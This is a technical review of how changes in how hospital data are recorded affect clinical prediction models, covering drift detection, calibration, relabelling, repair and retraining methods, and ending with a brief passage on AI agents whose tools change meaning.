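Whether an alarm counts as false can depend on the measure of harm. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on emergency visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 455,496 later visits. The stability index for the patient's main complaint was above 0.25 in all but one quarter from 2018 to 2023, and a classifier could distinguish old visits from new ones with an AUROC of 0.701. The admission model's own AUROC averaged 0.875,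 higher than its 0.860 in training. Judged by the model's AUROC, the alarms were false, but the average gap between predicted and actual admission rates rose from 0.012 to 0.047, so for staff planning beds the alarms were correct. They still gave little indication of when the model got worse, because the index was high almost throughout, while most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022.

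Defenders of input monitoring reply that hospitals often have no other evidence until outcomes arrive. *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift* accepts that tracking accuracy would be ideal but calls it impractical where it means following patients for years. In the mental-health simulation, a monitor based on outcomes never raised an alarm if the outcomes arrived a month late, though this was a harsh test because the whole simulation covered only about 33 days. Kore and colleagues add that a change in the data can also affect outcome labels produced by software, so measured accuracy may look stable but be wrong.

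The best real example comes from Clalit Health Services in Israel, whose model predicts hospitalization over the next year. In March 2023, Clalit switched to a new test kit for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that damaged cells release. According to Noori and colleagues, an input monitor flagged the shift in mid-2023, and an investigation traced it to the kit. A full year of outcomes for the first patients scored after the switch would have become available only in March 2024. The harm was small. In simulations, the change would have moved the predicted risk by more than one percentage point for about 1% of patients after 18 months.

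False alarms can also be manageable. A laboratory that uses a neural network to look for leukemia cells received alerts on 26 of 874 samples in six months, according to *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach*. Most of the alerts came from unusual individual samples. The laboratory would have declared a shift only if at least five samples from one day had deviated in the same direction, and this never happened.

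Input monitors are therefore more useful for deciding when to investigate a model than whether to switch it off. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that US and European authorities stress monitoring but don't specify how to detect a decline in performance.

Newer methods try to estimate harm without outcomes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes one by Amoukou and colleagues that trains a second model to predict the first one's errors. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method that looks for new cases on which several plausible versions of a model disagree, and proves that this detects deterioration under certain assumptions about how the data change. Changes in how inputs are recorded can break such assumptions. A model that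 predicts errors also learns from old records what an input implies, so a redefined code can mislead it in the same way as the model it is meant to check.

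## Detecting a change from outcomes, reference cases and change notices

Comparing predictions with patients' later outcomes can reveal that a code has been redefined, even when every input looks normal. But outcomes arrive late, treatment alters them, and hospitals sometimes redefine them, so a hospital also needs to check the recording process directly.

### Tracking accuracy over time

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes month-by-month monitoring of two models in live use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. One predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. Its monitoring included the number needed to screen, which is how many flagged patients clinicians must assess to find one true case. The monthly median was 19 in the first year and 136 from February 2021. The number rose because the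 hospital had started using the model for a much broader group of patients, not because the model had got worse. The median in the original group was still 22.

The other model predicts readmission. Its ratio of observed to expected readmissions varied without a trend for two and a half years, then may have started to fall. Fewer readmissions than predicted could mean that care had improved or calibration had worsened. Davis and colleagues warn that this ratio can hide errors in particular ranges of risk. The redefined hypertension flag, for instance, would leave the ratio at exactly 1.

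Accuracy also varies by chance. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose AUROC was about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 across the quarters of that period. A monitor needs a rule for separating such swings from a real decline.

### A cumulative-sum chart

A common rule is the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, adapt to clinical models. Let c be the lowest acceptable share of flagged patients who have the event. If a hospital flags n patients in a week and y of them have the event, the shortfall is cn − y. An analyst who knew when the model had failed would add up the shortfalls since then. As nobody knows the date, the chart uses the largest total over all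 possible starting weeks:

C(t) = the maximum, over s ≤ t, of the shortfalls from week s to week t.

Each such total is either this week's shortfall alone or a total up to last week plus this week's shortfall. If negative values count as zero, the chart therefore needs only last week's value:

C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + cn − y).

The chart raises an alarm when C reaches a preset control limit. Suppose a hospital flags 20 patients a week for hypertension, 30% of whom normally have the event, and sets c at 25%, so the weekly shortfall is 5 − y. At the start of week 6, the flag's meaning changes and the true share with the event falls to 12%.

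| Week | Events among 20 flagged patients | Shortfall | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

With a control limit of 8, the patients in week 8, the third week after the change, trigger the alarm. By a rough calculation, this limit would cause a false alarm about once in six years. A higher limit would cause fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a real change.

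### How many patients pass before the alarm

If the event can happen at any time within 30 days, the hospital doesn't have the full results for week 8 until more than four weeks later. Meanwhile it continues to flag patients by the wrong rule. If a test needs the outcomes of n flagged patients and the hospital flags r a week, the number flagged before the change becomes visible is

n + r × 30/7.

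The table applies this to a single test with an 80% chance of detecting the fall and a 5% chance of a false alarm. It assumes the analyst knows when the change happened, so a real monitor would usually take longer to detect the fall.

| Fall in the share with the event | Outcomes needed | Flagged by then, at 20 a week | Flagged by then, at 200 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 12% | 33 | 119 (6 weeks) | 890 (4 weeks) |
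| 30% to 24% | 344 | 430 (21 weeks) | 1,201 (6 weeks) |

Most of the delay at the larger hospital comes from waiting for outcomes, whereas a modest fall takes months to detect at the smaller one mainly because it has so few patients. Davis and colleagues suggest that small organisations could pool their monitoring through the exchanges that already share health records between providers.

A monitor that uses only recent patients has a similar trade-off. A short window reacts quickly but is noisy, while a long one mixes old and new conditions. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* used the latest 2,000 patients to update its COVID-19 models.

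### Detecting calibration drift

*Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* cites nine real examples, collected by Luijken and colleagues, in which a new way of measuring a predictor made a model miscalibrated.

Davis, in *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*, developed a detector that keeps a running calibration curve, which gives the observed event rate at each level of predicted risk. The detector adjusts the curve slightly whenever a new outcome arrives, then checks whether the gap between predicted and observed risk is growing.

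For this last step the detector uses an adaptive window. *One or two things we know about concept drift* explains the best-known version, ADWIN. ADWIN stores a series of errors and, at every point where the series could be split in two, compares the average error before and after, allowing for chance variation. If the largest difference is too great to be chance, ADWIN signals a change and dates it to the point where that difference occurs.

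The estimated date helps an investigator look for a software update or a new laboratory test introduced at about the same time. It also shows which recent patients' data an analyst could use to update the model. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) presents the system as an alternative to updating on a fixed schedule, which research has found to be inefficient and sometimes harmful.

### Testing whether the old model is still the best

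A model's accuracy can fall because patients have become harder to predict, even if the model isn't out of date. In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) therefore trained one model on last year's data and another on this year's, then tested both on this year's patients. They counted a prediction task as changed only if the new model was significantly better and its AUROC was more than 0.01 higher.

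They applied this test to 242 outcomes between 2015 and 2020, using claims data on more than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They treated each combination of an outcome and a year as a task, for a total of 1,010 tasks. Across all patients, 98 tasks (9.7%) had changed, 62 of them in 2020. Of the 36 that changed before 2020, 32 involved laboratory results, and some of these changed because laboratories had begun recording tests differently.

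Comparing only the old model's accuracy in the two years flagged 72 tasks, but in 35 of them the new model did not improve on the old one enough to count as a change. The comparison also missed 61 of the 98 tasks that had changed. One of the missed tasks was predicting who would have a colonoscopy in 2020. The 2019 model had a higher AUROC in 2020 than in 2019, but a model trained on 2020 data did much better.

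Ji and colleagues also searched each task for a group of patients for whom the old model had become worse, and found one in 93.0% of tasks. This figure probably overstates the problem, because the search could use patients' outcomes to choose the group. It could therefore select patients whose outcomes happened to fit the new model better, even if the two models differed only by chance.

The method is more useful for audits than for early warning, since the new model needs enough recent patients with known outcomes.

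### When the outcome itself changes

Ji and colleagues found a real case in which a redefined outcome made a good model appear inaccurate. The model predicted low eGFR, a measure of kidney function. Around 2018, laboratories moved from an older formula, MDRD, to the CKD-EPI formula and filed the results under different names. A model trained on 2017 data to predict a low MDRD result might correctly identify a patient with poor kidney function in 2018, but the monitor would count the prediction as wrong because the laboratory had filed that patient's result under CKD-EPI.

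When Ji and colleagues combined the six versions of eGFR into one outcome, the 2017 and 2018 models both had an AUROC of about 0.91 on 2018 patients, so the 2017 model could still identify the right patients. If a hospital had retrained it on the MDRD label alone, the model would have learned which laboratories had not yet switched from MDRD.

Comparing old and new models does not help when one billing rule changes both a feature and the outcome code, as in the earlier example of masking, because the monitor scores both models against the same faulty label. Finlayson and colleagues recommend defining diseases using clinical data that do not depend on billing, which would also protect the monitor from such changes.

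### When an alert changes the outcome

Successful treatment after an alert can make an accurate model look wrong. Suppose 100 flagged patients would each have a 30% risk of the predicted event without extra care. Staff give extra care to 80 of them, chosen at random, and it halves their risk. Then 12 of the 80 and 6 of the other 20 have the event, so the recorded share is 18% instead of 30%, although the model is as accurate as before. A CUSUM chart with the settings above would raise an alarm after about six weeks.

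Because the hospital chose the 20 untreated patients at random, an analyst can correct for this with inverse propensity weighting. Each flagged patient had a 20% chance of going untreated, so each untreated patient counts as five. The 6 events then count as 30, which restores the 30% risk. The method works poorly if staff treat nearly every flagged patient, because the estimate then depends heavily on a few untreated patients. Withholding care at random may also be unethical.

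Feng and colleagues compared several monitors in simulations of a model that predicts a patient's risk of readmission with and without a follow-up appointment. A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment gave the fastest alarms when the model got worse for everyone, partly because successful treatment had already lowered the accuracy it measured. In other cases it was among the slowest.

The most sensitive method checked whether predictions were too extreme within groups of patients, given the care each patient received. It doesn't require random assignment, but it assumes that the record contains everything that influences both treatment choice and outcome. A recording change could break that assumption, for example if clinicians still see a warning sign that is no longer recorded.

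It is also possible to test whether predictions affect outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, assign predictions at random and compare what happens. If the event rate is a with one prediction and b with the other, their formula for the number of cases needed in each group is

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

N is 60 if alerts reduce the event rate from 30% to 15%, but about 1,740 if they reduce it only to 27%. With these values of N, the expected result lies exactly on the significance threshold, so the test would succeed only about half the time. An 80% chance of success takes about twice as many cases, and few hospitals would be willing to give thousands of patients random predictions.

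### Models that damage their own training data

Prevented events also appear as non-events in the data used to train later models. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, using records of 130,000 intensive care patients from Boston and New York. They use the term "label inversion" for a change in the recorded outcome caused by a model's use.

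The first simulation used a model that predicts death. If 5% of its correct warnings prevented the death, one round of retraining on the resulting data lowered AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, specificity (the share of survivors the model did not flag) fell from 0.44 to 0.27. Part of this loss may come from another assumption, that 1% of patients whom the model had correctly judged safe then died because staff neglected them, because a few unexpected deaths among low-risk patients can lower accuracy considerably.

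One model can also affect another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a kidney injury model whose warnings prevented some later deaths, then trained a new model to predict death. When half of the correct kidney warnings worked, 185 of the 1,074 deaths disappeared from the training data, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. When both models ran at once, acting on one model's prediction changed the patient's condition, which could make the other model's prediction obsolete.

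The final version of the study appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023. *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (I.M. Matters, 2023) reports that specificity fell by 9% to 39% after retraining and by 8% to 15% for the new model. When the two models ran together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

These results come from simulations with assumed treatment effects, not from observations of hospitals. They are still a good reason to record whether staff acted on each prediction, as Vaid and colleagues recommend. Without that record, an analyst cannot tell a prevented event from a false alarm. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which monitoring that accounted for the effect of predictions on outcomes could avoid harmful retraining.

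### Evidence that does not wait for outcomes

A reference case is an input whose correct output is known and which a hospital runs repeatedly. For example, staff could enter an invented patient with a glucose of 90 milligrams per decilitre into a test copy of the record software, then check that the model receives 90 and returns the expected score. If the model received 5 or a blank after an update, staff would see the fault at once.

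A reference case has to enter the recording process as early as possible. If an engineer feeds the case straight to the model, the test covers only the model and would miss a renamed item or a faulty conversion. Even a case typed into the record software cannot show that nurses have begun to chart less often. To test for a change in coding habits, a hospital could give coders the same patient charts every year.

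Parallel recording means processing the same real patients in both the old and new ways for a time. The Michigan comparison of live and warehouse data did this after the fact. The method can detect a redefined flag even if the flag is as common as before. If a new definition of hypertension removes the flag from 50 of 1,000 patients and adds it to 50 others, 10% of records differ. The chance that n patients recorded both ways include no mismatch is then 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 29 patients. One mismatch could be a clerical error, so a hospital would want more than 29 patients, but it would not have to wait for any patient outcomes. The hospital needs to start parallel recording before it switches off the old process.

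A second source for the same fact can show whether a change is real. Blood transfusions were the second source when coded diagnoses of anemia after childbirth tripled, and clinical criteria were the second source for sepsis. The second source has to be independent, because two billing codes may change together, and so may two measurements from the same new software.

Reviewers can also read a sample of charts to see what a code now means. If 30% of flagged patients have the diagnosis, a sample of 100 would estimate that share with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, which is small enough to notice a fall to 12%. Reviewers cannot recover findings that nobody wrote down, and they may disagree about the diagnosis.

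*Validation is not enough* recommends using partial outcomes or related early events to check calibration before the full results arrive. For example, a hospital could count readmissions within seven days while it waits for the 30-day figure. This check could be misleading if patients start returning sooner or later than before, so the final outcomes are still needed.

Staff may notice a problem before any of these methods detects it, as the nurses in Michigan did. Davis and colleagues add that clinicians can recognise when a model has stopped being useful even though its accuracy is stable. But clinicians are less likely to notice alerts that fail to appear.

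### The checklist of Finlayson and colleagues

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* lists 14 questions for finding changes that could affect a model, of which three concern technology, six patients and settings, and five behaviour. The letter divides the work between clinicians and a governance committee, which relies on the IT department for notice of technical changes.

| Area | Changes to look for | Governance committee and IT | Clinicians |
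|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | New devices, code systems or record software | Check how each model's inputs map to new software before the switch, and monitor inputs and scores closely afterwards | Report faulty mappings and changes in how staff collect data |
| Population and setting | New patient groups, clinics, treatments or diseases; seasonal effects | Run a model silently before using it in a new setting, and track its accuracy and calibration | Report unfamiliar kinds of patients and risks that seem consistently too high or too low |
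| Behaviour | New payment incentives, ordering habits or disease definitions; overreliance on AI | Ask departments about coming changes in coding, and recheck a model when the criteria for its outcome change | Report subtle changes in practice and models that depend on diagnosis codes |

The committee must also make reporting easy and tell clinicians what happened to their reports. The letter does not test whether hospitals that use the checklist find more problems. The checklist works only if someone knows which models use the item about to change, so a hospital needs a list of every model's inputs.

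Advance notice also makes statistical monitoring more sensitive. If the laboratory announces a new troponin test, an analyst can monitor troponin alone from the date of the switch, using a 5% significance level without the Bonferroni correction for 181 measurements. The analyst then needs about 40% as many patients for the same chance of detecting a change.

### What regulators ask and what hospitals do

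US and European authorities call for monitoring but prescribe no method, so makers and hospitals largely choose their own. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians from August 2026, describes monitoring after a model's release as rarely funded and even more rarely mandated. It also reports that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared most AI devices based on retrospective studies at a single site. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* therefore warns hospitals not to treat market authorisation as proof that a model is safe for their own patients.

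Many hospitals do little checking of their own. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national US sample from 2024 in which 58.1% of hospitals monitored models after deployment, but most of those did not check continuously for drift. In the same sample, 47.4% of hospitals did not evaluate accuracy after deployment. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* adds that many health systems lack the infrastructure and expertise for routine monitoring.

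Kolla and colleagues, who studied the Veterans Affairs risk score, propose regular audits that a model would have to pass to stay in use, much as regulators monitor drugs after approval. Regulators would set limits on drift, and hospitals would warn users when a model exceeded them. Such limits would have to specify which outcomes count and how long to wait for them. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* lists how to audit calibration when outcomes are delayed or sparse as an open research question.

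## Repairing a model after its inputs have changed

Once a hospital knows that the meaning of a recorded value has changed, the right repair depends on how much information the change destroyed. Several repairs don't require new patient outcome data, so the hospital can make them immediately.

| Change to the value | Repair | What the repair needs |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed | Map the new name to the old one | A list of matching names |
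| Split | Add the parts back together | A list of the parts |
| Merged | Merge the old values in the same way and refit the model | Old records |
| Rescaled | Convert to the old unit | The conversion factor and the date of the switch |
| Redefined | Recompute the old value, or refit | The raw measurements, or new records with outcomes |
| Recorded at a different time | Rebuild the old records with the new timing and refit | The time of each entry |
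| No longer recorded | Find a substitute, or refit without the feature | Records that hold both values, or old records alone |
| Recorded for different people | Refit | New records with outcomes |

When a value has been merged or lost, old records are enough to refit the model because the other inputs still mean what they did. In the earlier example, the model gave every patient a 2% risk after the hypertension flag vanished. Refitted on the old records without the flag, it would give everyone 4.8%, which is at least right on average.

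A mapping between old and new diagnosis codes has to be ready on the day the records switch. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* describes a model of heart failure and stroke risk, trained on records up to the end of 2013. Its AUROC fell gradually at first, then rapidly between October and December 2015, when the records switched to ICD-10.

Software can draft a mapping by comparing the codes' descriptions. The method in *On embedding-based automatic mapping of clinical classification system* (2026) turns each description into a list of numbers and pairs the codes whose lists are most alike. Standard text models often miss that two differently worded descriptions mean the same thing, so the method adds each code's place in the hierarchy and a short paraphrase from a language model. Someone still has to check the pairs, because a wrong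 match introduces another recording change.

### Recalibration

Recalibration keeps the model and corrects its output. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) sets out the usual levels. The main one fits a line to a sample of recent patients with known outcomes:

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk).

The simplest version fixes the slope b at 1 and fits only the intercept a. Isotonic regression is more flexible and replaces the line with a step function that never decreases.

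Maximum likelihood, the standard fit, restores the average risk. The best value of a makes the sum of (outcome − new risk) over the sample zero, so the predicted number of events equals the observed number. But patients with the same old risk still share the same new risk, and if b is positive, the ranking of the rest stays the same. AUROC depends only on this ranking, so it cannot change.

For the redefined hypertension flag, fitting an intercept alone would change nothing, because the average prediction was already correct. Fitting both the intercept and the slope gives a = −1.66 and b = 0.39, which changes the predicted risks of 30% and 2% to the actual rates of 12% and 4%. A policy that treats everyone above 15% would then treat nobody. AUROC stays at 0.58, so the model is no better at finding the patients who will have the event.

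Recalibration fully corrects for some changes. The glucose monitor that read 10 units too high added 0.5 to every patient's log-odds, so an intercept of −0.5 restores each patient's original risk. But a change of units in one of several inputs distorts some patients' scores more than others, so no single linear adjustment of the scores can undo it.

Recalibration needs few patients, but some of them must have the outcome. If 3% of patients have it, about 1 in 20 samples of 100 patients will contain no cases, and the fit will fail. Refitting the whole model needs far more data. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (2026) tested refitting on samples of 250 newly labelled adolescents, which typically included only 19 to 27 suicide attempts. Refitting lowered the median AUROC by about 0.04 compared with leaving the score unchanged.

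A correction can also be out of date by the time it takes effect. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) studied models that predict clicks on advertisements. In one of its two test periods, all three models predicted too few clicks on Sunday and Monday and too many by Wednesday. Recalibrating on recent data usually helped where a model was miscalibrated, but it sometimes did harm.

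### What the repairs have achieved

*Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) found only 15 clinical studies that had tried to repair a model after its data shifted. Calibration worsened in all 11 studies that measured it, but discrimination (how well a model ranks patients, usually measured by AUROC) declined in only three of the 12 that measured it. The repairs generally preserved calibration but did not consistently preserve discrimination. Refitting improved calibration in several studies, though often no more than recalibration did.

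All three studies that found worse discrimination used data from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, while the nine that found no worsening, or were unsure, covered several centres. Severe losses of discrimination may therefore be less common than the Boston examples suggest, although pooling many centres could also hide a drop at one of them. Having clinical experts group the items was the only repair of the inputs that reduced the loss of discrimination.

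*Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025) followed three models of surgical outcomes from 2014 to 2023 and updated each when a monitor detected poor calibration. The updates stabilised calibration for the mortality and pneumonia models but did not restore their accuracy. For the readmission model, six recalibrations restored both. Recalibration can restore accuracy if accuracy depends on the size of the predictions and not only on their order.

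Updating a model when monitoring shows a need can also take less work than updating it on a schedule. According to *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), Davis and colleagues kept a kidney injury model well calibrated for six years with one retraining and two recalibrations.

### How much old data to keep

Retraining a model means choosing between recent records, which resemble today's, and a longer history, which has more patients. Zhou, Chen and Lipton compared models trained on the latest four years of records (four months for COVID-19) with models trained on all records up to the same date, and tested each model on all later periods.

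Models trained on the full history and models trained on a four-period window often performed similarly when new. As the models aged, those trained on the full history were more reliable in every data source but one. Cutting the full history down to the size of the window removed this advantage in the intensive care, liver transplant and chest X-ray data, so the advantage there had come from the number of patients. For breast and lung cancer, models between 8 and 22 years old still did better when trained on the reduced history than on the window. The history's greater variety probably helped there, as it may have done when the lung cancer codes disappeared in 2003.

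The exception was a national file of 941,140 patients hospitalised with COVID-19, where training on only the latest four months gave better models than training on a longer history, no matter how old the models became. The file had few features and many patients, and the disease was changing quickly, so the extra history added mostly outdated cases.

Old records help in retraining only if each measurement has the same name in the old and new data. This is probably why the models that Nestor and colleagues retrained on unmapped records recovered so slowly. A hospital should therefore map the names to a common set before it decides how much history to keep.

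*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests a compromise called ADAPT on suicide risk models at Mass General Brigham, using records that span the switch to ICD-10 and the pandemic. ADAPT fits a separate model for each year and considers weighted mixtures of them. It discards mixtures that predict poorly on current patients, then picks the model with the best worst-case performance, assuming any remaining mixture could describe the future. The table compares ADAPT with simpler choices. Loss is the difference in AUROC between a model trained in the test year and an eight-year-old model, divided by the amount by which the newer model's AUROC exceeds 0.5.

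| Training method | AUROC in the training year | Loss after eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Current year only | 0.763 | more than 17% |
| All years pooled | 0.800 | 12.1% |
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 7.7% |
| Worst case over all past years | 0.730 | 5.2% |

The most stable method was also the least accurate. It protects equally against a return to the conditions of any past year, so it reduces the weight of every feature whose effect has varied, including useful ones.

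The team had already grouped the ICD codes into categories shared by both versions, so the study did not test raw code changes. The outcome also came from ICD codes, and recorded self-harm rose abruptly at the switch between versions, so some of the shift was probably in the labels. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that ADAPT assumes future changes will resemble past ones.

### When the label's definition changes

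More data can make a model worse if the old and new labels mean different things. One simulation used 112,972 encounters at four hospitals from 2018 to early 2022. The first model learned to predict sepsis under its 1991 definition, which relies on signs of inflammation. From January 2021, the labels followed the current definition, which relies on organ failure. After every 4,000 encounters, the researchers retrained a boosted-tree model on all the old and new records.

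For most of the simulation, the retrained models had a lower AUROC than the unchanged model. Two patients with identical records could have different labels depending on their admission date, so the retrained models learned a blend of the two definitions of the label. Dropping the oldest records as new ones arrived did not help.

The researchers then relabelled the old records using the new definition and rebuilt the model. Its AUROC was 0.877, compared with 0.852 for the original. Ordinary retraining when the definition had not changed produced a similar gain, from 0.853 to 0.874. Relabelling took little effort here because software could compute most of the new definition from stored measurements. Where a label depends on a coder's judgement, someone would have to reread the charts.

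### Methods that prepare for unknown changes

Some methods try to make a model robust before anyone knows what will change. Domain generalisation trains on several past periods or hospitals and favours relations that hold in all of them. Domain adaptation also uses inputs from the new period, usually without outcomes. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (Guo, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) reports "little to no success" with such methods in clinical medicine, citing an earlier test by the same group. Adaptation is particularly hard when a value has been redefined, because the inputs alone may look exactly as they did before.

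Their alternative was a foundation model, a network that developers train once on a large amount of unlabelled data and reuse for many tasks. They trained theirs on the records of up to 1.8 million Stanford patients to predict each patient's codes for the next day. A logistic regression for each outcome then used the model's summary of a patient as its input. The comparison model was a logistic regression on counts of codes. They trained both on admissions from 2009–2012.

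In tasks where performance declined, AUROC fell after five to nine years by an average of 3% with the foundation model and 7% with the counts. For admission to intensive care in 2017–2021, the falls were 3.3% and 8.0%. For readmission, AUROC fell more with the foundation model (7.3%) than with the counts (4.4%). The results for calibration were mixed.

The foundation model also received the broader categories above each code, so an unfamiliar code could still count towards a familiar category. Part of its advantage may come from this grouping rather than from training on unlabelled records.

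### Models that read codes as text

A foundation model with a fixed list of codes cannot use a code outside that list. *Unifying Heterogeneous Electronic Health Records Systems via Text-Based Code Embedding* (Hur, Lee and colleagues, 2021) replaces each code with its written description, so that a new code gets a representation similar to that of an existing code with a similar description.

In *PORTER*, Guo, Vettese and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by describing the same events, from the same admissions to a children's hospital in Toronto, first in a standard vocabulary and then in the hospital's own terms. This fits the definition of a recording change almost exactly. The two vocabularies shared only two descriptions. Average AUROC over 74 tasks fell from 0.884 with the original names to 0.848 with the new ones, which the main network had never seen. A model trained on the new names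 from the start scored 0.873. When the team gave each description a random list of numbers instead of one based on its meaning, the score was 0.780, so using the names' meaning raised the score by 0.068.

The main network stayed fixed, but each task had a final logistic regression, which the team apparently refitted on records with the new names. That would explain why even random numbers scored well above 0.5. The experiment is therefore good evidence that text preserves meaning when names change, but not that a predictor in daily use would keep working after a renaming without being refitted.

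In *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders*, Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026) used a general language model to read the descriptions of medical codes. On UK Biobank, a large British health study, it scored 0.751, compared with 0.736 for a foundation model that recognised only 16% of the codes there. Restricted to those same codes, the language model scored 0.743, so about half of its advantage came from wider coverage. On Stanford data, a model based on counts did slightly better than either, and the language model took almost 22 hours to process what the foundation model processed in six minutes.

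Text cannot supply distinctions that nobody used to record. In *Ontology-Compiled 2D Clinical State Fields with Bidirectional Diffusion Encoders* (2026), a system trained to assign ICD-9 codes to clinical notes switched to ICD-10 without further training. It recovered 32% of diagnosis codes but only 8% of procedure codes, which specify details such as the surgical approach and the device used. Text also doesn't help when a code keeps its title but changes its meaning, as "Other specified bacterial diseases" did.

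### Leaving unstable features out

A hospital can avoid some repairs by leaving out features that depend on coding rules or charting habits, and the case for this is strongest when a feature adds little. If a feature raises AUROC by g in normal times and lowers it by h after an unnoticed change, leaving it out is better on average when the model spends more than g/(g + h) of its time in use in the changed state. For the diagnosis codes in the sepsis network of Yang and colleagues, g was about 0.004 and h about 0.146, so the threshold is under 3%.

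It is less clear whether to keep the features Pike studied, which describe the timing and frequency of measurements. They improved predictions for later patients at the same hospital but made the model more fragile. With these features, log loss, a measure of error that penalizes confident mistakes heavily, was 0.032 higher when Pike deleted the last 12 hours of readings than when the same number were deleted at random. Without the features, the difference was 0.007.

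However, removing these features can make predictions less accurate. When Pike trained models on patients from many hospitals, the timing features improved predictions at hospitals the models had not seen, and also in Boston. A model trained on records with many different charting habits may learn which patterns hold across them. Retraining on records with fewer measurements also restored the features' advantage after it had disappeared. Removal therefore makes the most sense for a hospital that has only its own records and cannot reliably detect a change.

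### When retraining learns an error

Automatic retraining treats the newest records as correct. Suppose a faulty connection turns every temperature above 39°C into a blank for two months. A model retrained on records from those months learns to associate blanks with danger. When someone repairs the connection, blanks again come mostly from healthy patients, and the model raises alarms for them.

Testing the new model on held-out patients would not reveal this, because their records contain the same fault. In the earlier example of masking, one billing rule distorted both the hypertension flag and the outcome code. A model retrained on those records would learn risks of 30% and 2%, when the real risks were 12% and 4%, and would still pass its test with an AUROC of 0.78.

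Even with correct records, an automatic system accepts many useless updates. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, examined the common rule of accepting any update that scores higher on validation data. On held-out data, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates failed to improve the model or made it worse. Among updates accepted for gains of half a percentage point or less, the share was 38% to 64%. Sunaryono's alternative chooses an update on one part of the data, tests it on another, and accepts it only if the gain is clearly larger than chance would produce. This cut the share to 1.7% or less, but the method would not detect a recording error that affects every part of the data.

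A model's mistakes can also enter its training data, for instance when a false alarm leads a clinician to record the diagnosis. The review by Guo and colleagues describes simulations by Adam and colleagues in which refitting on all available data helped protect a model against this. Slightly adjusting the existing model also worked, if the adjustment used all the historical data. Labels from before the model was in use presumably diluted the errors. The same dilution slows a model's recovery after a genuine change, so a hospital that retrains automatically needs some labels from outside the usual recording process, such as a sample of charts that clinicians have reviewed, to tell a genuine change from the model's own errors.

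## How AI agents respond when their tools return something different

Someone has to remap or refit a clinical model after a recording change. An AI agent might adapt without help, because its language model reads the names and descriptions of its tools each time it uses them. Several experiments from the second half of 2026 tested whether agents do this.

### What an agent reads and who can change it

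At each step, an agent's language model receives the user's request, a list of tools, the results of earlier tool calls and sometimes notes from past tasks. Agents often access these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to other software.

| Input | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| List of tools | A calendar, a task list and a mail client | Whoever runs the agent, or the vendor of a tool server |
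| Descriptions and argument formats | "Priority is an integer from 1 to 4" | The tool's vendor |
| Returned data and logs | Rows from a sales table | The vendor, the owner of the database, or the developer of any program in between |
| Stored notes and past conversations | "Priority 4 is the highest" | The agent writes them, but a change in the tool can make them wrong |

The people who change a tool don't have to tell the agent. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, point out that an MCP server can replace its tool definitions mid-session, while notes from earlier sessions stay the same. They also found that interfaces to the task manager Todoist differ on whether priority 1 or priority 4 is the highest. Weekday 0 is Monday in Python but Sunday in JavaScript, so a vendor that rewrote a tool from one language to the other could shift every weekday by one without changing the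 tool's description.

Unlike a clinical model, which only reads records, an agent also writes them. If a task manager reversed its priority scale, an agent could misread the priorities of existing tasks and assign the wrong priorities to new ones.

### Interface drift, changed meanings and real changes

Suppose an agent looks up a shop's weekly revenue, and the tool normally returns 450 (in thousands of dollars) in a field called "revenue".

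- Interface drift: the vendor renames the field "sales_total", and it still holds 450. The agent only has to use the new name.
- Changed meaning: the field is still called "revenue" but now leaves out refunded purchases, so it holds 430. The agent should not compare this figure with last week's.
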